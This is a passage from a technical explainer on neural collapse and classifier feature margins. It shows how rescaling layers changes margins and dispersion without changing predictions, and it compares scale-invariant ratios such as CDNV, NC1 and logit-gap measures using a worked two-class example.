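Collapse is nearly complete on easy datasets but far from complete on hard ones. Zhu and colleagues, whose training method adjusts margins class by class, note that in Papyan's measurements the ratio ended near 0.0001 on MNIST and above 1 on a version of ImageNet with 600 images per class. They also divide each class's dispersion by the length of its mean vector, finding an average of about 0.33 on ImageNet and 0.00075 on MNIST. For class A in the running example, this value is 1.12 / 5.39 = 0.21, so a typical ImageNet class is more spread out, relative to its mean, than class A.

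This ratio probably understates the spread within each class relative to the distance between classes, because the length of a mean vector is its distance from the origin. ReLU features are never negative, so their class means tend to share a large common component. Class A's dispersion is 21% of the length of its mean but 53% of the distance from its mean to the global mean.

*Neural Collapse Is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) proves that when such networks have the lowest possible training loss, including a penalty on large weights, they are nearly collapsed, and more nearly so the deeper they are. Training may not reach that minimum, so some spread can remain. Zhu and colleagues attribute the remaining spread on ImageNet partly to the difficulty of the task and partly to common training practice. Engineers usually stop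 training when accuracy on held-out images stops improving, long before the end of the terminal phase, and they augment the data by showing the network randomly cropped or distorted copies of each image. Papyan and colleagues instead trained for hundreds of epochs (passes through the data) without augmentation.

### Errors in measuring the spread

Too few examples per class can make the classes look much better separated than they are. The squared error of a class mean computed from n examples is, on average, the within-class variance divided by n. This variance is a sum over all coordinates, so in a layer with hundreds of units the error can exceed the real distance between the classes. These errors spread the estimated class means apart, which inflates the between-class variance.

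Gawade and colleagues give a formula for the resulting ratio in Gaussian input data, and it also holds for features if all classes have the same spread. The expected value is about (n − 1) / (ns + 1 − 1/C), where n is the number of images per class, C is the number of classes, and s is the true between-class variance divided by the true within-class variance. With ten classes and s = 0.1, the true ratio of within-class to between-class variance is 10, but the formula gives about 2.9 for five images per class, 8.3 for fifty and 9.8 for five hundred.

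Estimating the full covariance takes even more data than estimating its trace. The deviations of n feature vectors from their mean span at most n − 1 directions, so the 500 training images of a CIFAR-100 class cannot determine the covariance of a layer with 512 units. The class's estimated covariance is singular, so any measure that inverts it is undefined. Papyan's NC1 avoids this by inverting the between-class covariance instead.

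Spread measured on the training images may differ from the spread on new images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows a network whose features collapsed on CIFAR-10's training images but not on its test images. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, had proved that collapse carries over to new images if each class has enough training images. They measured collapse by the variances of two classes relative to the squared distance between their means. Their guarantee depends on how closely the average features over the training images match the averages over all possible images. Because the network was fitted to those training images, the match can be poor even with thousands of them.

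Dropout, which sets random features to zero during training and scales up the rest, has to be off when the features are recorded. If it zeroes each coordinate half the time and doubles it otherwise, class A's mean stays at (5, 2), but its variance rises from 1.25 to 31.5. Image augmentation also adds spread, though much less. Measuring the spread over augmented images is fine if that is the quantity of interest, but if one network is measured on augmented images and another on plain ones, the difference in spread may come from the images rather than the networks.

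Unequal class sizes change the total variance even when the features stay the same. If class A had nine times as many examples as class B and the rectangles didn't move, the global mean would shift towards A and the between-class variance would drop from 4.5 to 1.62. The total variance would then be 2.87 instead of 5.75, and a margin divided by its square root would be 41% larger. Papyan and colleagues avoided this by drawing equal numbers of images from each class. Giving each class equal weight in the averages also works. For k-variance, k should be the same for every class. If k is always half the class size, a large class gets a lower value than a small one with the same distribution of features, because larger groups can be matched more closely.

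## Working out what a layer rescaling does to each measure

In the running example, multiplying the last hidden layer by ten and dividing the head's weights by ten made every feature ten times as large and left the logits unchanged. The general rule takes a few lines of algebra, and most mistakes in applying it come from the biases, which do not all scale by the same factor as the weights in their layer.

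### The compensated case, line by line

Let u be the list of numbers that reaches the last hidden layer, V and c that layer's weights and biases, and W and b the head's. The last hidden layer computes z = Vu + c and applies the activation φ to each entry, so the penultimate feature is h = φ(z) and the logits are s = Wh + b. A compensated rescaling multiplies V and c by a positive number a, divides W by a, and does not touch b. Then:

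1. The last hidden layer computes aVu + ac, which is a(Vu + c) = az.
2. ReLU turns az into a·φ(z), because multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign. The positive entries grow by a and the negative ones still become zero, so every feature h becomes ah.
3. The head computes (W/a)(ah) + b = Wh + b. Every logit is the same as before, and so is every logit gap.
4. The distance to rival class j is the logit gap divided by the length of w_y − w_j. The gap is the same and the length is a times smaller, so the distance grows by a.
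5. The class mean grows by a, so each deviation from it grows by a and each squared deviation by a². The within-class variance therefore grows by a², and the class dispersion, its square root, grows by a.

The distance for every rival class is multiplied by the same factor a, so the nearest rival stays the same. The minimum, the mean and every percentile of the feature margins are therefore also multiplied by a. So are the mean distance to the class mean and the Wasserstein-1 k-variance, since both are distances.

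Step 2 is the only step that depends on the activation. It works for every positively homogeneous activation, including leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero. The factor has to be positive because with a = −1, ReLU would pass on exactly the entries it used to replace with zero.

Step 1 works only if the hidden bias is scaled by the same factor as the weights. A unit with one input, a weight of 1.5 and a bias of −0.5 outputs 4.5 − 0.5 = 4 when the input is 3. Multiplying both the weight and the bias by ten gives 45 − 5 = 40, ten times the original output. Multiplying only the weight gives 45 − 0.5 = 44.5, which becomes 4.45 instead of 4 after division by ten in the head.

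Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) work out the case of deeper networks in an appendix to *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. Suppose we multiply the weights of each layer k by a factor a_k, and the factors of all the layers multiply to one. The input to layer k is then multiplied by a₁a₂…a_(k−1), so the weighted sum in layer k is multiplied by a₁a₂…a_k, and we have to multiply the layer's bias by the same product. For the head, the product covers every layer and equals one, so its bias doesn't change.

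### Which two layers

If both rescaled layers come before the penultimate feature, neither measure changes. Suppose we multiply the second layer's weights and biases by a and divide the third layer's weights by a. The second layer's outputs are multiplied by a, but the third layer's result is the same as before, since (W₃/a)(ah₂) + b₃ = W₃h₂ + b₃. Everything after that point, including the penultimate features, is therefore unchanged.

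However, Jiang and colleagues point out in a footnote that distances measured at the second layer do grow. Each of the three hidden layers in their predictor therefore has its own arbitrary scale, and only the scale of the input comes from the data.

The two layers can be any pair in the network. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) defines a layer-wise reparameterisation as multiplying the weights of one layer by a positive number and dividing those of any other layer by it. If the first layer is multiplied by a and the head is divided by a, the outputs of every hidden layer in between are multiplied by a, and their biases must be too. The penultimate features are then multiplied by a, just as they are when the last hidden layer is the one scaled up. The factor can also be spread across several layers. In a network with five hidden layers, multiplying each by 1.585 makes the penultimate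 features ten times as large.

### Rescalings that change the logits

Scaling the head's weights and bias by a multiplies every logit gap by a. It also multiplies the length of w_y − w_j by a, so the feature margin stays the same. The features do not change. With a head ten times as large, the corner at (4, 2.5) has logits of 40 and 25. Its gap is 15 instead of 1.5, and its distance from the diagonal is still 15 / 14.14 = 1.06.

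The change does affect the network's confidence. The softmax, the usual formula for turning logits into probabilities, gives that corner a probability of 0.82 for class A with the original head and 0.9999997 with the larger one. A larger head therefore lowers the training loss without correcting any labels, so gradient descent enlarges the head. Zhu, Huang and Yao (2018), in *On Breiman's Dilemma in Neural Networks*, observe that dividing a network's outputs by any positive constant leaves its errors unchanged. They also cite a proof that the weights in logistic regression, which is equivalent to training the head on fixed features, grow only logarithmically with training time, so training ten times as long adds a roughly constant amount to them.

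The opposite change is to multiply the last hidden layer's output by a and leave the head's weights alone. If the head's bias is also multiplied by a, the logits, the feature margins and the dispersion all grow by a factor of a. Szymanski and colleagues use this case to prove that the mean margin can be arbitrarily large. They fix the head's weight vector at length one and let its bias grow with the features, so the boundary moves outwards with the points.

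In a network with L weight layers (L − 1 hidden layers and the head), one can also multiply all the weights by a. Each layer passes its factor on to the next, so the weighted sum in layer l is multiplied by a^l, provided its bias is multiplied by the same factor. The penultimate features and the feature margins are then multiplied by a^(L − 1), and the logits by a^L. In a 20-layer network, making all the weights 1% larger makes the feature margins 21% larger and the variance 46% larger.

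In *The Asymmetric Maximum Margin Bias of Quasi-Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Kunin, Yamamura and colleagues (2022) call a network quasi-homogeneous if its outputs all scale by the same factor only when different parameters are scaled at different rates. In their two-layer example, multiplying both layers' weights and the hidden bias by √2, and the output bias by 2, doubles the output, which agrees with the rule above.

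Each entry in the table below is the factor by which a rescaling multiplies a quantity when the hidden biases follow the rule that Dinh and colleagues give. None of these rescalings changes any predicted label.

| Change, with a > 0 | Logit gap | Feature margin | Class dispersion | Within-class variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden layer × a, head weights ÷ a, head bias fixed | 1 | a | a | a² |
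| Two layers before the penultimate feature, one × a and the other ÷ a | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Head weights and head bias × a | a | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Last hidden layer × a, head weights fixed, head bias × a | a | a | a | a² |
| All L layers' weights × a, bias of layer l × aˡ | a^L | a^(L−1) | a^(L−1) | a^(2L−2) |

Every row can be worked out from p, the product of the factors on all the hidden layers, and q, the factor on the head's weights. The features, the feature margins and the dispersion are multiplied by p, the variance by p², and the logits by pq, provided the head's bias is also multiplied by pq.

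### The running example with a factor of ten

Scaling the last hidden layer by ten makes class A's features (40, 15), (40, 25), (60, 15) and (60, 25). Their mean is (50, 20), and each feature differs from it by 10 in the first coordinate and 5 in the second, so its squared distance from the mean is 125.

| Measure for class A | Original network | Hidden layer × 10, head ÷ 10 | Head × 10 | Both × 10 |
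|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit gap of the closest corner | 1.5 | 1.5 | 15 | 150 |
| Minimum feature margin | 1.06 | 10.6 | 1.06 | 10.6 |
| Mean feature margin | 2.12 | 21.2 | 2.12 | 21.2 |
| Class dispersion | 1.12 | 11.2 | 1.12 | 11.2 |
| Within-class variance | 1.25 | 125 | 1.25 | 125 |

The four networks agree on the label of every possible input. But the second and fourth have much larger raw margins and dispersions, so ranking the networks by margin would put these two far above the others, and ranking them by dispersion would put them far below. The minimum margin divided by the dispersion is 0.95 in all four.

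### What goes wrong with the bias

The example has no head bias, so it can't show any problem a bias might cause. If class A has a bias of −1, its logit is the first coordinate minus one, and the boundary moves from the diagonal to the line where the first coordinate exceeds the second by one. The four corners of class A then have logit gaps of 1.5, 0.5, 3.5 and 2.5, so the head still labels them all correctly. It also still labels class B correctly.

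Now shrink the features tenfold and leave the head alone. The corner at (4, 2.5) becomes (0.4, 0.25), where A's logit is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6 and B's is 0.25. The other three fare no better:

| Original feature | Gap with bias −1 | Shrunken feature | Gap with bias −1 | Gap with bias −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1.5) | 1.5 | (0.4, 0.15) | −0.75 | 0.15 |
| (4, 2.5) | 0.5 | (0.4, 0.25) | −0.85 | 0.05 |
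| (6, 1.5) | 3.5 | (0.6, 0.15) | −0.55 | 0.35 |
| (6, 2.5) | 2.5 | (0.6, 0.25) | −0.65 | 0.25 |

Shrinking the features pulls both rectangles towards the origin, but the boundary stays 0.71 units from the origin, with the origin on B's side. The head therefore gives all of class A the label B, and accuracy on the eight examples falls from 100% to 50%. With a bias of −0.1, the boundary moves towards the origin by the same factor as the features, and every gap is exactly a tenth of what it was.

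People can make the same mistake while trying to compensate, because "multiply the head by ten" can be taken to mean multiplying all its parameters. If the features shrink tenfold and both the head's weights and its bias grow tenfold, A's bias becomes −10, its logit at the first corner is 4 − 10 = −6, and class A is again entirely on the wrong side. The bias should scale by the same factor as the logits, so in a compensated rescaling, where the logits don't change, the bias shouldn't either. Scaling every parameter in the network by one number also breaks this rule, because the biases of later layers need higher powers of the factor than the weights do.

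Errors in the other direction are easier to miss. If the features become ten times as large and the head is unchanged, with its bias still −1, every label is still right. But the gap of the corner at (4, 2.5) is now 15 − 1 = 14 instead of 0.5, so its distance from the boundary has grown by a factor of 28 instead of 10. Checking accuracy would not reveal this. A better test of a compensated rescaling is to compare the logits before and after on real inputs, and to accept only differences the size of rounding errors.

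### Other activations

GELU and SiLU, smooth relatives of ReLU common in recent networks, do not satisfy step 2. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) notes that for GELU, SiLU and the logistic function, φ(az) = aφ(z) can hold for all z only if a = 1. For tanh and sine, *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (2024) gives 1 and −1 as the only possible values of a, and a = −1 only flips the sign of features, which doesn't change any distance.

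GELU has no exact rescaling symmetry, but a GELU network whose units mostly receive inputs far from zero can be rescaled almost as freely as a ReLU network. GELU multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, so it is close to ReLU except near zero. An input of 1 gives 0.841. If that input is scaled up to 10 and the head divides the output by ten, the result is 1.000, which is a noticeable change. An input of 4 gives 3.9999, and the same rescaling gives 4.0000, so the result barely changes for units like those behind class A's first coordinate.

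Tanh keeps every coordinate between −1 and 1, so features can't be inflated without limit. They can be shrunk if the activations are small, because tanh is almost linear near zero. It turns 0.2 into 0.197 and 0.02 into 0.0200, so a tanh network with small activations can make its features ten times smaller and its head ten times larger with an error of about 1%.

*Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (Dong and Cheng, 2026) covers every activation, including ReLU, for which multiplying the input by a multiplies the output by a fixed power of a. If the activation squares its input, the power is 2. Multiplying the incoming weights by 10 then makes the features 100 times as large, so the head's weights must be divided by 100 to keep the output the same. In the table of factors, every a that comes from passing through the activation would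 become a².

Networks with no activation between the last hidden layer and the head allow the widest range of rescalings. According to *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022), the identity activation commutes with every invertible matrix, so one can stretch the feature space by different amounts in different directions and undo the stretch in the head. In the running example, stretching the plane tenfold along the diagonal doesn't change any feature margin, because the diagonal is parallel to the boundary, but it raises class A's variance from 1.25 to 63.1.

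### Normalisation layers

Batch normalisation subtracts the batch average from each unit's value z and divides the result by the batch standard deviation. If the weights and bias that produce z are multiplied by the same positive factor, the average and standard deviation scale by that factor too, so the output doesn't change, as Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) show in *Neural Mechanics*. Multiplying V and c by ten therefore leaves the features unchanged, and also dividing the head's weights by ten only makes the head smaller.

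The freedom to rescale returns after normalisation, because the layer usually multiplies each unit's value by a learned gain and adds a learned shift. These play the roles of V and c, so if we multiply the gains and shifts by a and divide the head's weights by a, the derivation holds from step 1. At test time, batch normalisation uses averages and standard deviations stored during training. Anyone who multiplies the weights before it by a in a trained network must therefore also multiply the stored averages and standard deviations by a, and the variances by a².

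Layer normalisation works on one example at a time. *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) describes its bare form, which subtracts the average of the feature's d coordinates and then rescales the result to length √d. This keeps the centred feature's direction but discards its length. If a bare layer normalisation stands directly before the head, every feature lies at a distance √d from the origin (22.6 for 512 units) whatever the earlier layers do, so the class dispersion cannot exceed √d. A learned gain brings back the arbitrary scale factor.

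Shaffy and colleagues found that this factor can affect what a network can do with weights of limited size. Their example is a single attention layer that counts the spaces in a text of up to L characters and reads off the count with one weight vector. If the normalisation after the attention step has no learned gain, the length of the largest vector in the model must grow as L^(3/2) for the rounded count to be right. With a learned gain, it only has to grow as L^(3/4). The read-out needs the same amplification in both cases, but the gain multiplies the weight vector, so each can supply the square root of that amplification. For a given function, then, the size of the read-out weights depends on how much of the amplification the gain supplies.

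### Residual connections

In a residual network, a block's output is its input plus what the block computes, x + F(x). Multiplying the block's last layer by a gives x + aF(x), which is not a multiple of the original sum. For example, if a unit's input is 3 and the block adds 1, the output is 4. With a = 10, the output is 13. No single factor in the head can undo this change for every input.

Both branches have to scale by the same factor. To get 40, the incoming value has to be 30, so the layers that produced it must also scale, back to wherever the shortcut begins. In a plain residual ReLU network without normalisation, multiplying the first layer's weights and bias by a, and only the biases in later layers, achieves this, since each block then receives inputs that are already a times as large. If each block ends in batch normalisation, the gains and shifts in all the blocks that feed the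 same shortcut have to be multiplied by a.

A shortcut from the raw input removes the freedom to rescale layers without changing the network's output, because the input itself cannot be rescaled. Kunin, Yamamura and colleagues give a small example in which each hidden unit adds one input coordinate directly to its weighted sum. The only way to scale this network's output is to scale the last layer. Its margins still change when the weights do, but compensated rescaling cannot produce networks that compute the same function with different margins.

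### What fixes the scale in a trained network

One might object that nobody multiplies layers by ten in practice, and that training settles on some particular scale. It does, and weight decay is the clearest reason. Weight decay adds a penalty to the training loss that is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Let P be the sum of squares for the last hidden layer, V and c together, and Q the sum for the head's weights. After a compensated rescaling by a, the two layers contribute

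a²P + Q/a²

to the penalty. The rest of the loss depends only on the logits, so it is the same for every a. The derivative with respect to a is 2aP − 2Q/a³, which is zero when a⁴ = Q/P. At that value both terms equal √(PQ). A network that minimises the penalised loss must therefore have equal sums of squares in adjacent layers, since otherwise a rescaling would lower the penalty at no cost. The argument also holds for each hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights separately.

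In the running example, the head's two weight vectors give Q = 2. Suppose the last hidden layer has P = 32. Then a⁴ = 1/16 and a = 1/2, so the weight-decay penalty is smallest when the features are half as large. This rescaling reduces the penalty from 34 to 16, the minimum margin from 1.06 to 0.53 and the dispersion from 1.12 to 0.56.

This gives every function a definite scale, but the scale isn't comparable across networks. Suppose one engineer applies the same weight decay to every layer, and another makes it 16 times stronger on the last hidden layer and 16 times weaker on the head. The smallest penalty over all rescalings depends on the two strengths only through their product, so both engineers are minimising the same objective over functions. But the second engineer's features will be four times smaller, and so will the margins.

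With batch normalisation, weight decay may no longer fix the scale. Some training recipes apply weight decay to the weights but exempt gains, shifts and biases. The penalty then contains Q/a² for the head and no term for the gain, so it keeps falling as the gain grows and the head shrinks, and has no minimum. The size of the features then depends on when training stops.

Without weight decay, training preserves traces of the starting point. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved that gradient flow, the idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, keeps the difference between the squared norms of adjacent layers constant. (The squared norm of a layer is the sum of its squared weights.) The proof is short if one starts from the rescaling. The loss is the same for aV and W/a whatever the value of a, so its derivative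 with respect to a is zero. At a = 1 that derivative is

V · G_V − W · G_W = 0,

where G_V and G_W are the gradients of the loss for the two layers. Gradient flow moves V at the rate −G_V, so its squared norm changes at the rate −2V · G_V, and the head's squared norm changes at the rate −2W · G_W. The two rates are equal, so the difference stays as it was. With biases, the hidden layer's sum includes c. Du and colleagues prove the result for each hidden unit first and add up over the units to get the one for layers.

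If the weights start small, the differences between the layers' squared norms also start small, and the layers end up with nearly equal norms. Du and colleagues tested this on a three-layer ReLU network trained on 1,000 data points with small but finite steps. From a balanced start, the squared norms after 10,000 steps were 42.90, 43.76 and 43.68. They then drew all the weights from the same distribution. The first layer had many more weights than the others, so the squared norms started at about 10, 1 and 0.1. They ended at 55.50, 45.65 and 45.46. The difference between the first two layers' squared norms changed little, from about nine to about ten, but their ratio fell from about 10 to 1.2 because both norms had grown.

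Real training combines finite steps with weight decay, and *Neural Mechanics* derives how the difference between two layers' squared norms changes under both. The initial difference shrinks as e^(−2λt), where λ is the strength of the weight decay and t is the learning rate times the number of steps. Finite steps add a term that depends on how much larger one layer's gradients are than the other's, and this term can have either sign. The formula almost perfectly matched the measured differences between the fourth and fifth convolutional layers of VGG-16, a convolutional network with 16 weight layers, trained on a reduced version of ImageNet.

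The decay can be slow. With a learning rate of 0.1, a weight decay of 0.0001 and 100 passes through 100,000 images in batches of 256, t is about 3,900 and e^(−2λt) is about 0.46, so nearly half of the initial imbalance would remain at the end of training. Two networks that differ only in their initial weights can therefore learn the same function but have different feature scales.

Some training methods rescale layers on purpose. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) describes "teleportation" methods, which take an ordinary training step and then move to another set of weights that computes the same function. Its algorithm, PathCond, searches for an equivalent network with better training properties. During such a run, the raw class margin could jump at a teleportation without any change in the predictions.

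Raw margins are therefore most trustworthy for comparing networks with the same architecture, initialisation and training recipe, where the differences may be mostly real. Researchers usually want to compare networks that differ in width, depth, weight decay or type of normalisation, and the scale also varies between those networks.

### How researchers came to see the problem

Support vector machines don't have this problem, because their user chooses the features before training, which fixes the unit of the margin. In 2017, Szymanski and colleagues studied what happens when the features can change. They trained support vector machines on photographs of toys from two classes, using a feature map with one adjustable setting. As they increased the setting, the widest achievable margin grew steadily, but the test error fell and then rose, so the widest margin did not give the best accuracy.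 Their proof about stretched margins explains how this can happen in a deep network.

The same year, Dinh and colleagues used the rescaling to criticise a different measure, the flatness of the loss. A popular hypothesis held that networks generalise better if the loss rises only slowly when the weights change. Compensated rescaling can change that rate by any factor. If the first layer's weights shrink tenfold and the second layer's grow tenfold, a given step in the first layer's weights has ten times the effect on the output, and the curvature of the loss in those directions grows a hundredfold. Dinh and colleagues proved that every minimum with some curvature has an equivalent one, with identical outputs, that is arbitrarily sharp. Another definition of sharpness is the largest loss within a small distance of the minimum. They showed that rescaling can raise this too, because shrinking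 the first layer enough puts the zero matrix within that distance, and a network with a zero layer gives the same output for every input.

Dinh and colleagues' result rules out flatness, as then defined, as the reason for good generalisation, because two networks with the same test accuracy can have any two values of it. The same holds for a raw feature margin or a raw class dispersion. A measure that a rescaling can change may still correlate with accuracy among networks that nobody has rescaled, and Dinh and colleagues acknowledge that the minima found by ordinary training do tend to be flatter when the network generalises well.

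Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, apply the argument to a set of measures meant to judge a trained network from its weights alone. Most of them are sums or maxima of the eigenvalues of WᵀW, a matrix that describes how strongly a layer stretches its inputs in different directions. Multiplying a layer's weights W by b multiplies these eigenvalues by b². This gives the theorem that, in a two-layer ReLU network, a compensated rescaling can push a layer's value of any of these measures, with one exception, above or below any positive number.

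They add that averaging over both layers leads to the same conclusion, but this is only partly true. Rescaling can make the average of the largest eigenvalues arbitrarily large, but it cannot bring the average below the square root of their product, for the same reason that weight decay has a minimum. The average of their logarithms doesn't change, because one layer gains 2 ln b and the other loses 2 ln b.

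The exception in the theorem is the exponent of a power law describing the eigenvalue distribution. Its standard estimate depends only on ratios between eigenvalues, so the factor b² cancels. Mason-Williams and colleagues had to challenge it by means other than rescaling. They trained 100 ReLU networks on MNIST in which every layer's exponent was between 2 and 6, the range that the method's proponents associate with good training. They then reset single layers to their initial weights. Resetting some of the middle layers hardly reduced accuracy, yet it often moved the exponent far outside that range. A measure can therefore be unaffected by rescaling and still change when the network's behaviour barely does.

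## Choosing a ratio that a rescaling cannot change

A compensated rescaling by a factor a multiplies the feature margins, the class dispersion and the distances between class means by a. Dividing one of these lengths by another cancels a. Several such ratios are in use, but most change when each hidden unit is rescaled by its own factor.

### Four ratios that cancel a uniform factor

Jiang and colleagues divide the feature margin by the square root of the total variance, which they call total variation:

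feature margin / √(total variance).

The rescaling multiplies each feature's deviation from the global mean by a, so it multiplies the total variance by a² and its square root by a. It also multiplies the margin by a, so the ratio of the margin to the square root of the total variance does not change. With the minimum margin, this ratio is 1.06 / 2.40 = 0.44 for class A.

All the classes in a network share this denominator, so dividing by it doesn't change their order. The denominator also grows when the classes move apart. If the centres of the two rectangles were twice as far apart, class A's minimum margin would triple, from 1.06 to 3.18, but the ratio would rise only from 0.44 to 0.73.

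Dividing by the spread of the class itself avoids both problems:

feature margin / class dispersion.

Rescaling does not change the ratio of margin to dispersion. The proof is the same, since the dispersion also grows by a factor of a. Class A has a ratio of 1.06 / 1.12 = 0.95, and if the centres were twice as far apart, the ratio would be 2.85.

The class-distance normalised variance, or CDNV, uses no margin at all. In 2021 Galanti and colleagues defined it for two classes i and j as

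CDNV = (v_i + v_j) / (2‖μ_i − μ_j‖²),

where v is the within-class variance and μ the class mean. A low value means tight, well-separated classes. The rescaling multiplies both variances and the squared distance by a², so the factor cancels. The example gives (1.25 + 1.25) / (2 × 18) = 0.069.

Two later papers drop the constant 2. *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers* (Galanti, György and Hutter, 2022) uses only the variance of class i, which suits a measure of a single class. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti, 2026) adds both variances. On the running example these versions give 0.069 and 0.139, so a twofold difference between two papers may come from the definition alone.

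The last candidate is NC1, the trace of Σ_W Σ_B⁺ divided by the number of classes. Rescaling multiplies the within-class covariance by a² and divides the pseudo-inverse of the between-class covariance by a², so NC1 does not change. NC1 is also 0.069 in the example, but only by coincidence, because the line between the two class means runs at 45 degrees to both axes and exactly half of the within-class variance lies along it.

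CDNV compares two classes at a time, while NC1 averages over all of them. Galanti and colleagues chose the pairwise form because it made their theoretical analysis easier. The pairwise form can also reveal a single badly separated pair. If two classes out of a hundred nearly coincide, their CDNV is very high, but a global average of the variances may barely change.

### One factor for each unit

The units of a layer in a ReLU network can be rescaled by different factors. *Path-conditioned training* defines a per-unit rescaling as multiplying one hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. Rescaling a whole layer is the special case in which every unit gets the same factor. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) states the rule for any ReLU network whose graph has no loops, and its results extend to networks with pooling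 and skip connections.

Suppose we multiply only the first unit of the running example by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten. Class A's features become (40, 1.5), (40, 2.5), (60, 1.5) and (60, 2.5), and A's weight vector becomes (0.1, 0). The logits of the closest corner are still 0.1 × 40 = 4 and 2.5. All four ratios change, even though no prediction does.

*Not all solutions are created equal* describes another function-preserving edit, duplicating a hidden unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies. Doing this to the first unit changes the closest corner to (4, 4, 2.5) and A's weight vector to (0.5, 0.5, 0).

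| Ratio | Original | Whole layer × 10 | First unit × 10 | First unit duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum margin / root total variance | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.082 | 0.41 |
| Minimum margin / class dispersion | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.149 | 0.82 |
| CDNV | 0.069 | 0.069 | 0.110 | 0.083 |
| NC1 | 0.069 | 0.069 | 0.218 | 0.105 |

The two lengths in a margin ratio now lie in different directions. Class A's spread is mostly horizontal, because we stretched that direction. But the head's weight on the horizontal coordinate is small, so the shortest path to the boundary is almost vertical, a direction we did not stretch. Dividing one length by the other is like dividing a room's length in centimetres by its width in metres.

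A different factor gives a different distortion. If we multiply the first unit by a, the ratio of minimum margin to dispersion is

1.5 / √(a² + 1.25 + 0.25/a²).

The ratio has a maximum of exactly 1 at a = 0.71 and falls towards zero as a becomes very large or very small, so the same classifier can have a ratio of 0.95 or 0.001.

Weight decay limits this freedom by balancing each unit's incoming and outgoing weights, but it doesn't fix a unit's scale if batch normalisation gains are exempt from the decay.

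*Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks* (Xu and Liu, 2023) uses a small example to show why NC1 fails. The class means differ only in the first of two features, which are uncorrelated within each class and each have within-class variance 1. If the between-class variance is also 1, the trace of Σ_W Σ_B⁺ is 1. Adding the second feature to the first leaves the differences between class means unchanged but raises the first feature's within-class variance to 2, so the trace becomes 2. A head could undo this change without any loss by subtracting the second feature.

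They also show that NC1 stays the same if a linear change acts separately on the directions that contain the class means and on the directions perpendicular to them. If the class means span the whole feature space, there are no perpendicular directions, so NC1 stays the same under every invertible linear change. Spanning the whole space requires more classes than features. The small vision transformers that Xu and Liu trained on ImageNet, with 192 and 384 features for 1,000 classes, meet this requirement, but their ResNet-50, with 2,048 features, does not.

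### A ratio made from the logits alone

The logits survive every one of these edits, so a ratio made only from logits must survive too. The natural candidate for class A is

logit gap / standard deviation of the logit gap within the class,

with either the mean gap or the minimum gap on top. Class A's four gaps are 2.5, 1.5, 4.5 and 3.5. Their mean is 3 and their standard deviation is 1.12, so the ratio is 2.68 with the mean gap and 1.34 with the minimum. Both stay the same when the first unit grows tenfold or splits in two.

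In *Improving Generalization of Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Margin Distribution*, Lyu, Wang and Zhou (2018) use the inverse ratio λ, the standard deviation divided by the mean, computed over the whole training set rather than class by class. They prove a bound on the generalisation gap that grows with (1 + λ)/(1 − λ). Here λ is 0.37 and the factor is 2.19. The class-by-class version and the argument that follows are derived here, not taken from their paper.

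Suppose an invertible matrix T changes every feature h to Th, and the head undoes it, so the new head weights W′ satisfy W′T = W. Then:

1. Each logit is W′(Th) + b = Wh + b, as before.
2. Each logit gap is therefore the same, and so are the minimum, the mean and the standard deviation of the gaps in a class.
3. The length of w_y − w_j is generally different, so the feature margin changes.

The same cancellation appears in the covariance. With v = w_A − w_B, the variance of the gap is vᵀΣv, where Σ is the covariance of class A. The change replaces Σ with TΣTᵀ and v with (Tᵀ)⁻¹v, so the T's cancel and the variance stays the same. They don't cancel in the class dispersion, because it doesn't include v.

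Multiplying the head's weights and bias by a multiplies both the gaps and their standard deviation by a, so the ratio still doesn't change. It is the only ratio so far that stays the same under all of these changes.

Scaling each unit by its own factor and reordering the units are the only invertible changes to a ReLU network's features that editing a layer's weights can produce for every possible input. If the network has no activation before the head, any T is possible, and the derivation covers that case too.

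With two classes, the ratio of feature margin to dispersion is never larger than the gap ratio (0.95 versus 1.34, for example). This is because the spread along one direction can't exceed the total spread, so the standard deviation of the gap can't exceed the length of v times the class dispersion. The two ratios are equal only if all the spread lies along v. A suitable T can bring them as close as one likes by shrinking every other direction, so the gap ratio is the upper limit of the margin ratio over all linear changes that the head undoes.

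With more than two classes, the rival class in the gap may differ between examples, so the standard deviation mixes distances to several boundaries. One can instead compute the mean and standard deviation of s_y − s_j separately for each rival j and report the smallest ratio, which also depends only on the logits.

Measuring the margin relative to the spread of the scores predates deep networks. *Maximum Relative Margin and Data-Dependent Regularization* (Shivaswamy and Jebara, 2010) showed that stretching the data misleads a support vector machine. In its two-dimensional example, each class lies on one of two parallel lines. Stretching the data raised the machine's margin from 1.24 to 1.51 and then 2.08, but reduced it from 41% to 28% and then 21% of the spread of the examples' scores. A boundary parallel to the two lines had a margin of only 0.71, but this was 100% of the spread at every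 scale, and the boundary would make no errors on new data from those lines.

They object to standard deviations, however, because these may describe data badly when it isn't bell-shaped. Their method limits the size of the largest scores instead. The analogue for class A is the smallest gap divided by the largest, 1.5 / 4.5 = 0.33. Rescaling doesn't change this ratio either, but it depends on just two examples, so one mislabelled photograph can make it useless.

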